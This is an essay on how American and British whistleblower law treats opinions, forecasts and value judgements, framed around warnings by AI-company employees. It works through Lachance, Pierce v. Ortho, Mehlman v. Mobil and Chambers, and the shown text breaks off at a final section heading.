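# Facts, opinions and predictions in whistleblower law, and what they mean for warnings about AI

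## What whistleblower laws protect: information, opinion, forecast and value judgement

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Lawyers call it a disclosure when a worker passes information to an employer, an authority or the public, and a protected disclosure if it meets the conditions in the statute. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012), in its report on the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, traced the American version to the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which Congress strengthened with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Those acts cover federal employees. Private-sector workers in the United States depend on separate statutes for particular fields, including nuclear power, aviation and publicly traded companies. Britain has one general law for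 public and private employers, which Parliament added to the Employment Rights Act 1996 through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*.

Whistleblower laws are easy to apply to a worker who reports a forged invoice, but harder to apply to engineers, doctors, scientists and researchers at AI companies, whose warnings often consist of a professional judgement that something will go wrong. Their colleagues may all have the same data, and the warning is one person's interpretation of it. Whether the law covers such a warning depends on what counts as "information", a word that the main American and British provisions both use but do not define.

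### The parts of a claim

A whistleblower claim has five parts: the worker made a disclosure, it concerned a wrong or danger listed in the statute, the worker reasonably believed that it did, the disclosure went to a recipient the law accepts, and the employer punished the worker for making it.

Courts divide these up in slightly different ways. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has heard most federal employees' whistleblower cases, listed four elements in *Lachance v. White* (1999): an official had power over the worker's job, the worker made a protected disclosure, the official used that power against the worker, and the disclosure and the punishment were causally linked. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the same court said the disclosure must be a "contributing factor" in the punishment, which is a low bar. The agency can still win by proving, with clear and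 convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure.

The two countries differ on who may receive a disclosure. A federal employee may tell almost anyone, including a newspaper, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order keeps the material secret. A British worker must choose a recipient who fits one of the routes in sections 43C to 43H of the 1996 Act. The cases in the following sections depend mostly on the content of the disclosure and the belief behind it, and the exact words matter on both points.

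### The two texts side by side

The American wording comes from section 2302(b)(8) of *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the part of the U.S. Code on the civil service, and the British wording comes from section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. According to a government factsheet on the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, the British list of wrongs includes sexual harassment from 6 April 2026.

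| | United States, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) | Britain, section 43B |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker passes on | "any disclosure of information" | "any disclosure of information" |
| Belief | the employee "reasonably believes" | "in the reasonable belief of the worker" |
| Link between information and wrong | "evidences" | "tends to show" |
| Listed wrongs | breach of any law, rule or regulation; gross mismanagement; gross waste of funds; abuse of authority; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | crime; breach of a legal obligation; miscarriage of justice; danger to any individual's health or safety; environmental damage; deliberate concealment of these; sexual harassment |
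| Future harm | implied by "danger" | explicit: "is likely to be" |
| Further limit | excludes lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes the disclosure evidences a listed wrong | the worker must reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest |

Neither text mentions opinions. "Information" suggests fact, but "evidences" and "tends to show" relate a fact to a conclusion, which somebody has to draw. The British phrase, "tends to show", is looser. Jeremy Lewis and John Bowers, two English employment lawyers, point out in *Whistling to no avail* (2018) that Parliament could have written "shows" but did not, which leaves room for a worker who has seen only part of the evidence.

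The American list includes terms that call for a value judgement, since nobody can report *gross* mismanagement or a *substantial* danger without judging how bad it is. The definition of gross mismanagement that the Senate committee endorsed also involves a forecast, because it covers a management action, or a failure to act, that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to the agency's ability to do its work. Section 43B covers the future more explicitly. Each original item on its list includes what has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, so a British worker can report a harm that has not occurred. The statute leaves open whether the forecast itself can be the information or whether the worker must supply something to support it.

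The American exclusion for policy decisions deals with value judgements. It gives no protection to an employee who merely thinks a lawful decision is unwise, though the committee insisted that real misconduct stays covered even when it results from a policy. The committee's report reprints two examples that an earlier Senate committee gave in 1978. A nuclear engineer who "questions the safety of certain nuclear plants" deserves protection, but an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains in general terms that the agency does too little for the environment does not get it. Both are voicing opinions, but the engineer's concerns particular plants and a particular kind of harm.

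### Five layers of a warning

Suppose an inspector for a highways agency writes to her manager about a cracked weld on a bridge.

- **Observation:** "The crack in the north girder weld was 25 millimetres long in March and is 40 now."
- **Inference:** "Heavy lorries are driving the crack, and it is growing faster."
- **Forecast:** "The girder will probably fail within two winters."
- **Value judgement:** "That is an unacceptable risk on a road this busy."
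- **Recommendation:** "Close the bridge to lorries until we have repaired the weld."

Anyone with a gauge can check the observation. Checking the inference takes another engineer, who might blame a bad original weld instead or say that two measurements are too few to show that a crack is growing faster. The forecast also depends on the inspector's assumptions about traffic and temperature. A colleague can check her calculation now, but no one will know until later whether the forecast was right. No measurement can prove or disprove the value judgement, although most people who accepted the forecast would share it. The recommendation implies that something is wrong but asserts nothing about the bridge.

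It would be odd for a law to protect only the observation here, because a 40-millimetre crack means little to a reader who knows nothing about steel. The inference and the forecast explain why the crack is a danger to the public, so the parts an opponent would dismiss as opinion are the ones that connect the facts to the statute's list. The recommendation, "close the bridge to lorries", could look like one side of an ordinary argument about repair budgets if it were sent alone.

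Real warnings rarely fit just one of these categories. "The north girder is failing" combines observation, inference and forecast, and a tribunal would have to decide how much of each it contains.

### Three jobs an opinion can do

The question "does the law protect opinions?" runs together three situations that need separate answers.

An opinion can itself be the thing disclosed. The inspector might write only that, in her judgement, the girder will fail. Lewis and Bowers argue that even this can convey information, because it is a fact that she holds the view, and a qualified person's view may itself tend to show a danger. They compare this to the law of misrepresentation in contract, under which a statement of opinion can imply that the speaker has reasonable grounds for it. The same warning about the girder from a toll collector would give the agency much less information. On this account,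 whether the law covers the words can depend on who says them. That is strange for a rule about content, but unavoidable once a statute links the content to what a reasonable person could conclude from it.

An opinion can also be *a conclusion drawn from facts in the same disclosure*. The inspector gives the two measurements and then explains what she thinks they mean. This is much safer for her, because the measurements remain if the conclusion is struck out, and the statute requires her to have a reasonable belief about what they show. She doesn't have to state that belief. Lewis and Bowers note that section 43B does not require an allegation (an accusation of wrongdoing), and that a cautious employee may put the point tentatively or as a question.

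Finally, an opinion can serve as *evidence that the speaker's belief was reasonable*, even if nobody disclosed it to the employer. For example, two other engineers might testify at the hearing that they would have read the crack the same way, or the inspector might point to her twenty years on steel bridges. Courts accept this sort of evidence but do not treat it as enough on its own. Expertise can also count against the person who has it. In *Lachance*, the Federal Circuit cited an earlier case in which a Treasury examiner's experience helped make his claim "untenable", because someone who knew the rules that well should have seen that nobody had broken them.

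### Reasonable belief

The disclosure in *Lachance* was largely forecast and value judgement. John White, an education specialist at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, worked with the colleges that taught on the base. In 1992 the Air Force brought in new quality standards for those colleges. At a meeting on 4 May White complained that the schools had been given too little notice and too little say, that some standards were too burdensome, and that they would seriously reduce the courses available on base. Four weeks later the Air Force moved him for 120 days to a lower-graded post at the same pay. The stated reason was that his supervisor had lost confidence in his support for the new standards.

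The Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employees, found for White. It held that he had shown a reasonable belief in gross mismanagement because he knew the programme well and colleagues in similar posts agreed with him. The Federal Circuit reversed. The judges said that agreement among colleagues was somewhat relevant, but that a shared belief can still be purely subjective, so the Board had to examine the grounds for itself. The test was whether a "disinterested observer" who had the important facts, both those the employee knew and those "readily ascertainable" by him, could reasonably see evidence of gross mismanagement in what the government had done. Congress has since written this test into section 2302 for every type of wrongdoing on the list.

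The observer has no stake in the quarrel, so the inspector's dislike of her manager does not affect the inquiry, and the U.S. Code now forbids tribunals to deny protection because of an employee's motive. The observer knows what the inspector knew, plus what she could easily have found out. If a drawing in the office file showed that a second plate carried the girder's load, that counts against her even if she never opened the file. It is enough that the observer could reach the inspector's conclusion, even if another reasonable observer might reach the opposite one.

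A mistaken warning can therefore still be protected. In *Elkassir v. General Services Administration*, a later Federal Circuit case that applied the same test, the administrative judge noted that an employee need not prove actual wrongdoing. The Senate committee called this a cornerstone of the law since 1978. If the second plate appeared on no drawing that the inspector could have obtained, the law would still forbid her agency to punish her for mistakenly warning that the bridge was unsafe. In Britain, too, the worker's belief must be genuine and reasonable. Lewis and Bowers note that a worker who makes factual claims she knows to be false is not protected, however alarming those claims would be if true.

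*Lachance* also said that the inquiry must start from a presumption that officials act properly, which only "irrefragable proof" could rebut. Irrefragable means impossible to refute, so read literally, an employee would have needed certainty to show a reasonable belief. The Board declined to apply the phrase when the case came back, and the Federal Circuit disowned it in *White v. Dep't of the Air Force* (2004). That decision also ended White's claim after twelve years of litigation. According to FindLaw's summary, the court held that he had no reasonable belief that he was disclosing gross mismanagement. The present statute requires only "substantial evidence" to rebut the presumption, which is less than a balance of probabilities.

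The 2004 decision also held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if the agency's error is "not debatable among reasonable people". This rule excludes almost every opinion, because an opinion, in the ordinary sense, is a conclusion that others could dispute on the same facts. The Senate committee objected that the phrase could be read as requiring proof that the misconduct had occurred, and in 2008 the Federal Circuit itself refused to extend the rule to warnings about danger. The rule matters more than the "irrefragable" episode to workers whose warnings are technical judgements because, unlike a test of what an observer could conclude, it leaves no room for disagreement among experts.

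### Why insist on facts, and why admit opinions

The practical argument for a facts-only rule is that people can act on facts. Lewis and Bowers, who oppose a narrow reading of "information", concede that the British law is partly meant to bring matters to people who can investigate them, and that an investigator usually needs something to act on. If a worker reports that "the crack is 40 millimetres long", a crew can go and measure it, but "I have a bad feeling about the north girder" may not lead to any inspection. Facts are also easier for a tribunal to assess, because it can check whether the worker reported them accurately without settling a dispute about metallurgy.

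Another argument against protecting opinions is that any disciplinary case could become a whistleblower case if a strongly held view were enough. Every workplace has people who think their superiors are making a mistake, and some of them are poor employees. The judges in *Lachance* wrote that the act "is not a weapon in arguments over policy", and the Senior Executives Association, which speaks for senior federal managers, raised the same concern with the Senate in 2003. In Britain, the wording of the statutes also supports a narrow reading. Under the Equality Act 2010, as Lewis and Bowers acknowledge, a person who makes a bare allegation of discrimination is protected from reprisal unless the allegation is both false and made in bad faith. Parliament could have protected allegations in the whistleblowing law too, but it chose the word "information".

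But expert opinion is usually available before the harm, when somebody can still prevent it, whereas the plainest facts about a collapsed bridge emerge afterwards. Richard Shepherd, the member of Parliament who introduced the British bill, wanted workers to feel safe to "sound the alarm", and early alarms contain little detail. Lewis and Bowers imagine a nurse who tells hospital managers that a named doctor is putting patients at risk, asks for an urgent meeting, and withholds the details until he knows whether they will keep his name confidential. Under a strict facts-only rule, the hospital could punish him before the meeting took place.

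Their main argument is that the reasonable-belief test already screens out weak claims. An unsupported hunch fails because nobody could reasonably think that it shows a danger, so courts gain nothing by first asking whether the hunch was "information". The Senate committee reasoned similarly about American law. It wanted judges to screen out weak claims by examining whether the belief was objectively reasonable, and to stop narrowing the meaning of "disclosure" for that purpose. This seems right as far as it goes, but most of the difficulty remains, because a tribunal that cannot assess the metallurgy still has to decide whether a reasonable engineer could have believed the forecast.

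The argument also depends on whether the disclosure itself must contain the supporting facts. Under the American test, the disinterested observer knows everything the employee knew, whether or not she put it in her letter. On that wording, an inspector who wrote only that the girder would not last two winters could rely on the measurements in her notebook, although the Federal Circuit has looked for specific allegations or evidence in cases about danger. Section 43B ties the belief to the information disclosed, which must itself tend to show the danger. Measurements left in the notebook therefore help a British inspector less, unless her manager already knew them or a tribunal lets her standing as an engineer make up for their absence.

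## Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical: a researcher's fear of harm treated as medical opinion

Neither of the statutes compared above would have helped Grace Pierce, a doctor at a private pharmaceutical company in New Jersey who lost her job in 1975 after objecting to a drug project. New Jersey had no general whistleblower law until 1986, so she sued under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey created a new right to sue for employees in her position but rejected her own claim. It saw the dispute over the drug as "a difference in medical opinions".

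### The loperamide project

Pierce joined Ortho in 1971 and by 1973 was one of its research directors. She oversaw new therapeutic drugs and set up the procedures for testing whether they were safe and effective. She had signed a secrecy agreement but was not hired for a fixed term, so she was an employee at will. Under the common law, either side could end the job at any time, for any reason.

In the spring of 1975 Dr. Pierce was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a treatment for diarrhoea, as a liquid for infants, children and old people. The formula, already on the market in Europe, contained a lot of saccharin. The lower court, the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court, said in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1979) that the level was apparently 44 times what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed in a 12-ounce soft drink, though no standard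 seemed to exist for saccharin in drugs. One of Ortho's own scientists said he knew of no preparation with as much, and called the level "not desirable" in a medicine for children.

On 6 March the whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin would have taken about three months to develop. Management then pressed the team to go ahead, apparently because the marketing division wanted it to, and by 28 March everyone except Pierce had given in.

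In 1975, the year of Pierce's dispute, scientists had not settled whether saccharin was dangerous. The FDA had taken it off the list of substances "generally recognized as safe" in 1972, after studies linked it to bladder cancer in rats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A history of saccharin*. The National Academy of Sciences published *Sweeteners: Issues and Uncertainties* in 1975. Two years later Canadian studies led the FDA to propose a ban, but Congress stopped the agency from changing its interim rule on saccharin for 18 months. The federal government dropped saccharin from its list of possible carcinogens in 2000, but some specialists objected, including the chairman of the National Academy's 1978 panel on saccharin, according to *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, a protest by the consumer group CSPI.

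Pierce wrote in a memorandum to the team on 21 April that the controversy over saccharin left no justification for asking the FDA for permission to use the drug. On 9 May she told her supervisor, Dr Samuel Pasquale, that the risk ruled out testing the formula on children or old people when a better one might soon be ready. She also told him that continuing would breach the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. Pasquale took her off the project. By her account, he told her at a meeting on 16 June that she lacked competence and productivity and could not get on with the marketing staff. She resigned the next day, in a letter that did not mention loperamide.

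When a lawyer later asked Pierce under oath whether using saccharin was, in her medical opinion, unsafe, she answered, "No. I didn't know." She said the question was one of potential harm and was controversial. Her answer accurately described the science in the 1970s, but it badly damaged her case.

### How the majority reasoned

The trial judge granted Ortho's request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one result. He remarked that at most the company had discharged Pierce over "a conflict in a medical viewpoint". The Appellate Division ordered a trial, but the Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed that order by six votes to one. Because there had been no trial, the judges had to read the facts in Pierce's favour. They assumed that Ortho had forced her out solely because of the loperamide dispute, so they had to decide only whether the law protected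 an objection like hers.

The court began with the at-will rule, which courts in other states had started to limit. Some had allowed claims by employees fired for serving on a jury or for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. The precedent closest to Pierce's case went against her. In *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, a salesman was fired after telling management that a new product was defective and dangerous, and he lost his lawsuit. The Pennsylvania judges thought him unqualified to make technical judgements, an objection that did not apply to Pierce.

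Justice Pollock, writing for the majority, set out a new rule that an employee can sue if her employer discharged her contrary to "a clear mandate of public policy". The mandate may come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or, in some instances, a professional code of ethics. The employee must point to a specific expression of the policy, and if she cannot, a judge may dismiss the claim before trial. Pollock accepted that professionals have a special duty to follow the recognised codes of their professions, which may oblige them to refuse an employer's orders. But he distinguished those codes from an employee's personal morals, which give her no right to keep the job.

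Pierce relied on the Hippocratic oath, in which a doctor promises to prescribe for the good of patients and "never do harm to anyone". The majority held that this general language did not specifically prohibit research that involved no human tests and could not lead to any without government approval. Pierce cited no other code and did not claim that the research broke a statute or amounted to malpractice.

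The majority relied heavily on the FDA's role. Before testing a drug on people, Ortho had to file an application describing its animal studies and planned clinical trials, and the agency then had 30 days to withhold approval. Ortho had not yet filed when Pierce stopped work. The majority wrote that "there was no risk" at that point and that she could not have harmed anyone by continuing. Pollock added that the case would have been very different if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing the drug on people anyway.

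Pierce had conceded that the safety of saccharin in the formula was medically debatable and that Pasquale was entitled to his view. Her lawyer told the judges that she did not intend to put that question to a jury or call experts on it. The majority therefore understood her to claim that Ortho should have stopped the research because the drug was controversial, and it found no public policy against research on drugs that are controversial but may do good. "Chaos would result", Pollock wrote, if one doctor's individual conscience could decide whether a project continued. He denied that he was restricting anyone's right to refuse work on grounds of conscience, but the employer was free to discharge a person who refused.

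### The dissent

Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but thought the majority's application of it "defies logical explanation". He found clear mandates in four documents that were far more specific than the oath: the World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki, its 1975 revision, the American Medical Association's guidelines on clinical investigation, and the Nuremberg Code, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. Under the 1964 declaration, investigators should stop non-therapeutic research "if in his or their judgment, it may, if continued, be harmful". The 1975 revision required doctors to abstain unless they were satisfied that the hazards were predictable. The Nuremberg Code required the scientist in charge to end an experiment if "good faith, superior skill and careful judgment" gave probable cause to expect injury. The FDA also used the Helsinki guidelines as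 minimum standards for foreign trials that drug companies submitted to it.

Under each code, the researcher's own professional judgement triggers the duty, and none of the codes sets a permitted dose. The Helsinki text also covers a prediction that harm "may" follow. On Pashman's reading, then, a doctor who acts on her opinion about a risk is doing what the codes require, and the majority's contrast between a professional code and a single doctor's judgement fails.

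He also answered the fear of chaos. Pierce had said what she thought and declined to work on loperamide, but she had not tried to stop the project, and Ortho had continued it by reassigning staff. Protecting her job would not have let her veto anyone else's work.

Pashman also doubted that the FDA could do what the majority expected of it, because nothing showed that the agency would have learned of the safer formula. He objected to the majority's point about timing as well, asking whether Pierce should have waited until somebody placed the first infant in front of her for a dose. An employer who knew that objections counted only at the last moment could arrange its work so that employees always objected too early to be protected. Finally, he thought it unfair to announce a rule on appeal and then reject a claim for failing to meet it. Pierce had drafted her complaint, which mentioned "ethical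 standards" and regulatory schemes in general terms, before anyone knew that she would need to name a code.

Pashman's fairness point seems to me the hardest to answer, since a trial would have been a small burden and might have settled whether the codes applied. His reliance on the codes is more open to dispute. They govern experiments on people, and in June 1975 Ortho was still some way from conducting one. So he had to treat the preparation as part of the experiment, which is plausible for the doctor responsible for recommending the drug for clinical use but less obvious for a chemist on the same team.

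### Opinion, missing rule or distant harm

The judgment gives three possible reasons why Pierce lost: she had only an opinion, she named no rule, and the harm was several steps away. Pollock also gives the example of a company that defies the FDA. The science there is just as uncertain, and the objecting doctor still has only an opinion about saccharin, yet she would apparently win. So holding a disputed opinion did not by itself defeat Pierce's claim.

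However, the example both adds a broken rule and brings the harm closer. Pollock said that he did not require unethical conduct to be imminent before an employee could refuse. If he meant it, an employee could refuse an early step that a clear rule forbade, even if any injury was far off. Another case he cited fits this reading. A New Jersey court had let an X-ray technician sue after she refused to perform catheterisations, because it would have been illegal for her to do so. Her claim did not depend on how likely patients were to be harmed.

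The best explanation for the decision is therefore that Pierce had no rule to rely on. The other two reasons help to show why the majority would not find one in the oath. The oath's "never do harm" is hard to apply to work that cannot yet hurt anybody, and the same problem arises when employees of AI companies object to a model before its release. The judges also did not want to choose between Pierce's reading of the oath and Pasquale's.

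This makes the test especially hard for scientific warnings to meet. Regulators usually set a specific limit after researchers have largely agreed on a danger, so an employee who warns earlier will often have no rule to cite and will tend to lose even if her judgement is sound. Later New Jersey decisions made this explicit. In 1996 the state's Supreme Court held that a "vague, controversial, unsettled" policy is not a clear mandate, and Pierce herself had called saccharin "controversial". The test is stricter than the disinterested-observer test for federal employees, under which a danger can qualify even if no rule forbids it.

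### Mehlman v. Mobil: a warning with a number behind it

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 put the idea behind *Pierce* into a statute. Among other things, it forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who objects to a practice that the employee "reasonably believes" is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety, welfare or the environment. The leading case on how the Act applies to an expert's judgement is *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation*, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 1998.

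Myron Mehlman was Mobil's director of toxicology and managed its environmental health laboratory. On 27 September 1989 he spoke in Tokyo to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary about the health hazards of petrol. One of his slides gave the benzene content of regular petrol in Japan as 2.5 to 3.5 per cent. By his account, the subsidiary's technical manager, Takashi Tsunemori, interrupted and said their own figure was 5.7 or 5.8 per cent. Mehlman replied that benzene was very poisonous and the concentration was too high. Tsunemori said the refinery was old and changing it would cost several hundred million dollars. Mehlman answered, "You reduce it or do not sell it".

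Mobil put him on special assignment when he got home ten days later, and fired him in November. The company said he had used its resources to help his wife's publishing business, and the managers who fired him denied knowing about his remarks in Tokyo. A jury disbelieved the company's reasons and awarded him about $3.4 million in compensation and $3.5 million in punitive damages. The trial judge set aside the verdict under the statute because he found no clear mandate of public policy. The Appellate Division restored it, and the Supreme Court agreed, four to two.

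Almost everything Mehlman contributed in that room was evaluation. The one new fact, the 5.7 or 5.8 per cent, came from the manager he was warning. Mehlman judged that the level was dangerous and recommended stopping sales. At trial he explained the forecast behind both, which was that he would have expected many thousands of people to be injured.

The court accepted his judgement partly because Mobil never disputed it. The company's witnesses said the petrol had contained less than 5 per cent benzene, and accepted that selling petrol with more would have been impermissible. That limit came from a guideline that the Japanese Petroleum Association, an industry body to which the subsidiary belonged, had set in late 1987 or early 1988. No Japanese law imposed the limit until 1991. The majority still treated the guideline as a clear mandate, because it had much the same practical effect as government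 regulation and confirmed a scientific consensus that nobody had challenged in court.

The judges in Mehlman's case also gave weight to rules that did not directly apply. A United States regulation required a poison label on products with 5 per cent benzene or more, and a Japanese regulation limited benzene in drinking water. Mehlman testified, without contradiction, that petrol with that much benzene would contaminate the water. An epidemiological study and a 1977 Mobil memorandum supported his position on toxicity. The soft-drink limit in Pierce's case also covered a different product, but it could have shown roughly where regulators thought the danger began. The 1980 majority did not discuss it.

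The statute also helped Mehlman because he did not need to have a particular public policy in mind when he objected. Mobil argued that he did, but the majority said the legislature had not meant "to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". It was enough that he reasonably believed the practice was harmful and that there was a substantial likelihood that it conflicted with some recognised source of policy. His lawyers could find the source afterwards, and the evidence about the petroleum guideline came from one of Mobil's own executives. Pierce had lost in part because she named only the oath.

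But a reasonable belief does not replace the mandate. A judge must decide whether a mandate exists, and the majority admitted that this often involves a value judgement. New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction for *Pierce* claims has a blank where the judge writes the policy. The jury decides only whether the employer fired the worker for a reason connected with that policy.

Justice O'Hern, dissenting with Justice Handler, thought the majority had blurred this line. He wrote that Mehlman, "just like Doctor Pierce", had disagreed with conduct that existing public policy did not clearly forbid. In his view, a private trade association could set company policy but not the public policy of Japan or New Jersey. American petrol had contained up to 5 per cent benzene until the early 1990s, and France had once experimented with fuel containing 10 per cent. He concluded that, at most, a policy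 was emerging in 1989, and that the later bans made it look clearer than it was. He would have ordered a new trial because the judge had given the jury a list of possible sources of public policy and let it choose.

O'Hern's history is fair, and it shows how much the result depended on how Mobil defended the case. If Mobil had called a toxicologist to testify that 5.7 per cent was tolerable, the case would have looked much more like a difference in medical opinions. The majority left room for that outcome by describing the protected employee as one who objects to conduct reasonably believed to be unlawful or "indisputably dangerous". A strict reading of "indisputably" would exclude nearly every contested forecast, much as the federal phrase "not debatable among reasonable people" does.

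Two other New Jersey decisions that the majority discussed suggest that the outcome usually depends on whether a specific standard exists. In one, a shop teacher who complained about bad air in a school's metal workshop won because an official safety guide required ventilation, although nothing showed that he knew the regulations. A ventilation expert's opinion at trial helped prove that the teacher's belief was reasonable. In the other, a drug company employee wanted the company to report raised liver enzymes to the FDA immediately. The employee lost because the changes were not serious and the company had agreed to report them eventually.

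Pierce would have had a stronger but still uncertain case under the 1986 statute. She could have cited the team's unanimous view of 6 March, the company scientist's words "not desirable" and the codes that Pashman found. Ortho could still have pointed to Pasquale's contrary opinion and the FDA review to come, and there was no saccharin limit for medicines against which to judge the formula.

Being responsible for drug safety would not have counted against her. In a 2015 case about Ethicon, a maker of medical products, the state's Supreme Court refused to hold employees whose job is to watch for safety problems to a higher standard, as the National Law Review's *New Jersey Supreme Court Rejects Heightened Standard For “Watchdog” Whistleblowers* reported. The plaintiff, who was responsible for evaluating the safety of Ethicon's products, had objected to the sale of some he believed were unsafe.

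## Chambers v. Department of the Interior: when a forecast of danger is specific enough

Grace Pierce lost her case because she could not name a rule that Ortho was breaking. A federal employee does not have to name one if she reasonably believes that her disclosure evidences "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a phrase that lawmakers have since adapted for AI companies. The statute does not define "substantial" or "specific". Most of the working definition comes from the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who told a newspaper in 2003 that she had too few officers, then spent seven years litigating over which of her statements the law protected.

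### The interview and the dismissal

Chambers, a former police chief in Durham, North Carolina, became chief of the United States Park Police in February 2002. The force is part of the National Park Service, within the Department of the Interior, and patrols the monuments, parks and parkways around Washington. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, decided not to seek more money for the force, and Chambers thought this left the public at risk.

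Chambers gave an interview to a Washington Post reporter on 20 November 2003, and the paper published it on 2 December. The same day she emailed Deborah Weatherly, who worked for the House subcommittee that sets the Interior Department's budget, to describe a "staffing and resource crisis". Her supervisor, Donald Murphy, the deputy director of the Park Service, had read the article by noon. He told a personnel officer to draft disciplinary papers urgently, and the officer stayed until eight that evening. At 6:20 p.m. Murphy emailed Chambers to forbid further interviews without clearance. He put her on paid leave three days later and proposed her dismissal on 17 December.

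Murphy listed six charges against Chambers. Three came from the interview, including one for public remarks about security and one for disclosing budget deliberations. Another came from her dealings with Weatherly, and the last two from quarrels with Murphy earlier in the year. Paul Hoffman, a senior Interior Department official, upheld all six and dismissed her in July 2004. In testimony on the House Oversight Committee's website (2012), Chambers recalled that a political appointee had meanwhile suggested the department would pay her $300,000 to resign.

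An administrative judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board threw out two of the charges, but upheld the dismissal and found that Chambers had made no protected disclosure. In 2006 a majority of the Board agreed, reasoning that a disagreement over policy is protected only if the policy's error is "not debatable among reasonable people", and that the right number of park police was plainly debatable.

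### The ruling of 2008 and its three factors

The Federal Circuit held in 2008 that the Board had used the wrong test. The "not debatable" rule came from John White's case, which concerned gross mismanagement, and Congress had listed danger to the public separately. Judge Prost acknowledged why the Board had confused the two. Every police budget leaves some risks uncovered, so almost any complaint about a police budget is both a policy argument and a statement about danger. But Congress had not meant to treat every danger in law enforcement as a policy matter. The Board had dismissed what Chambers told the reporter as "personal opinions" about funding. Prost answered that Chambers's "opinions about the consequences of the policy decisions" could have disclosed a danger.

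That sentence admits opinions, but only if the danger is substantial and specific. The court gave three factors for deciding whether it is:

- **Likelihood.** A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should get no protection.
- **Timing.** A harm likely in the immediate or near future counts for much more than one likely only in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm.** This means the potential consequences if it happens.

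According to the opinion, likelihood and timing affect how "specific" a danger is under the statute, and the potential consequences affect how "substantial" it is.

This is an unusual use of "specific". In ordinary English, a warning is specific if it identifies what will go wrong. "The north girder will fail in 2060" is specific even though the danger is distant, and "somebody will be hurt on our roads this week" is vague even though it is nearly certain. The court wanted warnings to be specific in the ordinary sense too, since it also quoted an older Board formula that denies protection to a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" involving no particular person, place or thing. In 2010 the court said that in the successful cases, the employee had either pointed to harm that had already happened or described "detailed circumstances" that made harm likely soon. The factors are guides,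 and in another 2010 case, *Auston v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, the court held that the Board does not err merely by failing to mention them.

Judge Mayer dissented in part. He agreed that the Board had confused two tests, but he saw no reason to send the case back. He thought a danger had to be as concrete as a landmine, and Chambers had warned only about "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors".

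### Her statements, one by one

When the case returned to the Board in 2009, one of its two members would have protected some of Chambers's statements and the other none, but both upheld her dismissal. She appealed again, and in 2010 the Federal Circuit ruled on only two of the statements. The Board, under new leadership, considered most of the others in January 2011.

| What Chambers said | Result |
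|---|---|
| *To the Post:* accidents have increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often has two officers instead of the recommended four | Protected (court, 2010) |
| *To the Post:* she has asked for $8 million more for next year | Not protected (court, 2010) |
| *To the Post:* drug dealers are again taking over smaller parks | Protected (Board, 2011) |
| *To the Post:* there are "not enough of us" to protect the green spaces | Left open by the court; protected as a summary of the drug-dealing complaint (Board, 2011) |
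| *To the Post:* 20 unarmed guards will soon work around the monuments | Left open by the court; both Board members had refused protection in 2009 |
| *To the Post:* officers work 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | Not protected (Board, 2011) |
| *To the Post:* her "greatest fear" is harm or death to a visitor or employee, or missing "a key thing" at a monument | Not protected (Board, 2011) |
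| *To Weatherly:* with two officers on the George Washington Parkway, police have had to "turn our backs on drunk drivers" | Protected (Board, 2011) |
| *To Weatherly:* people who travel on the parkways are "in jeopardy" | Protected as a summary of the drunk-driving complaint (Board, 2011) |
| *To Weatherly:* the crisis "will almost surely result in the loss of life" or the destruction of a monument | Not protected (Board, 2011) |
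| *To Weatherly:* the Park Service's ability to protect monuments and visitors is "increasingly compromised" | Not protected (Board, 2011) |

The court gave three reasons for protecting the remark about the Baltimore-Washington Parkway: more accidents are a serious danger to the public, Chambers had named a specific consequence that had already happened, and she had named a specific cause, the drop from four officers to two. The court wrote that the danger was more than likely, "indeed it was certain".

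The evidence was thinner than that language suggests. The sentence in the Post gave no accident figures or dates. A statistician would have wanted to know whether traffic had grown, or whether accidents had also risen on roads with full patrols. The court protected Chambers's disclosure of a fact about staffing, a fact about accidents and an inference connecting them, and it needed to find only that she reasonably believed the inference.

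She lost on the budget figure because she defended it as part of a larger message. Her lawyers conceded that asking for $8 million does not show a danger "in isolation", but argued that it supported her overall point that a lack of money caused a lack of officers, which endangered the public. The court replied that she had alleged no danger in connection with the number. This is hard to reconcile with the treatment of her general remarks in 2011, when the Board used the sentence about drunk drivers to support "in jeopardy". The difference seems to be that "in jeopardy" restates the danger in looser words, whereas the budget request concerns a cause two steps removed from the danger, so a reader could accept it without learning that anyone was at risk.

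The court did not rule on the statements about the green spaces or the unarmed guards, because one protected sentence was enough to defeat the whole charge about security remarks. The department had supported that charge with a single specification, a paragraph that listed several statements together. Under the court's earlier decisions, the Board cannot split such a charge and uphold only the unprotected part.

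### The forecasts that failed

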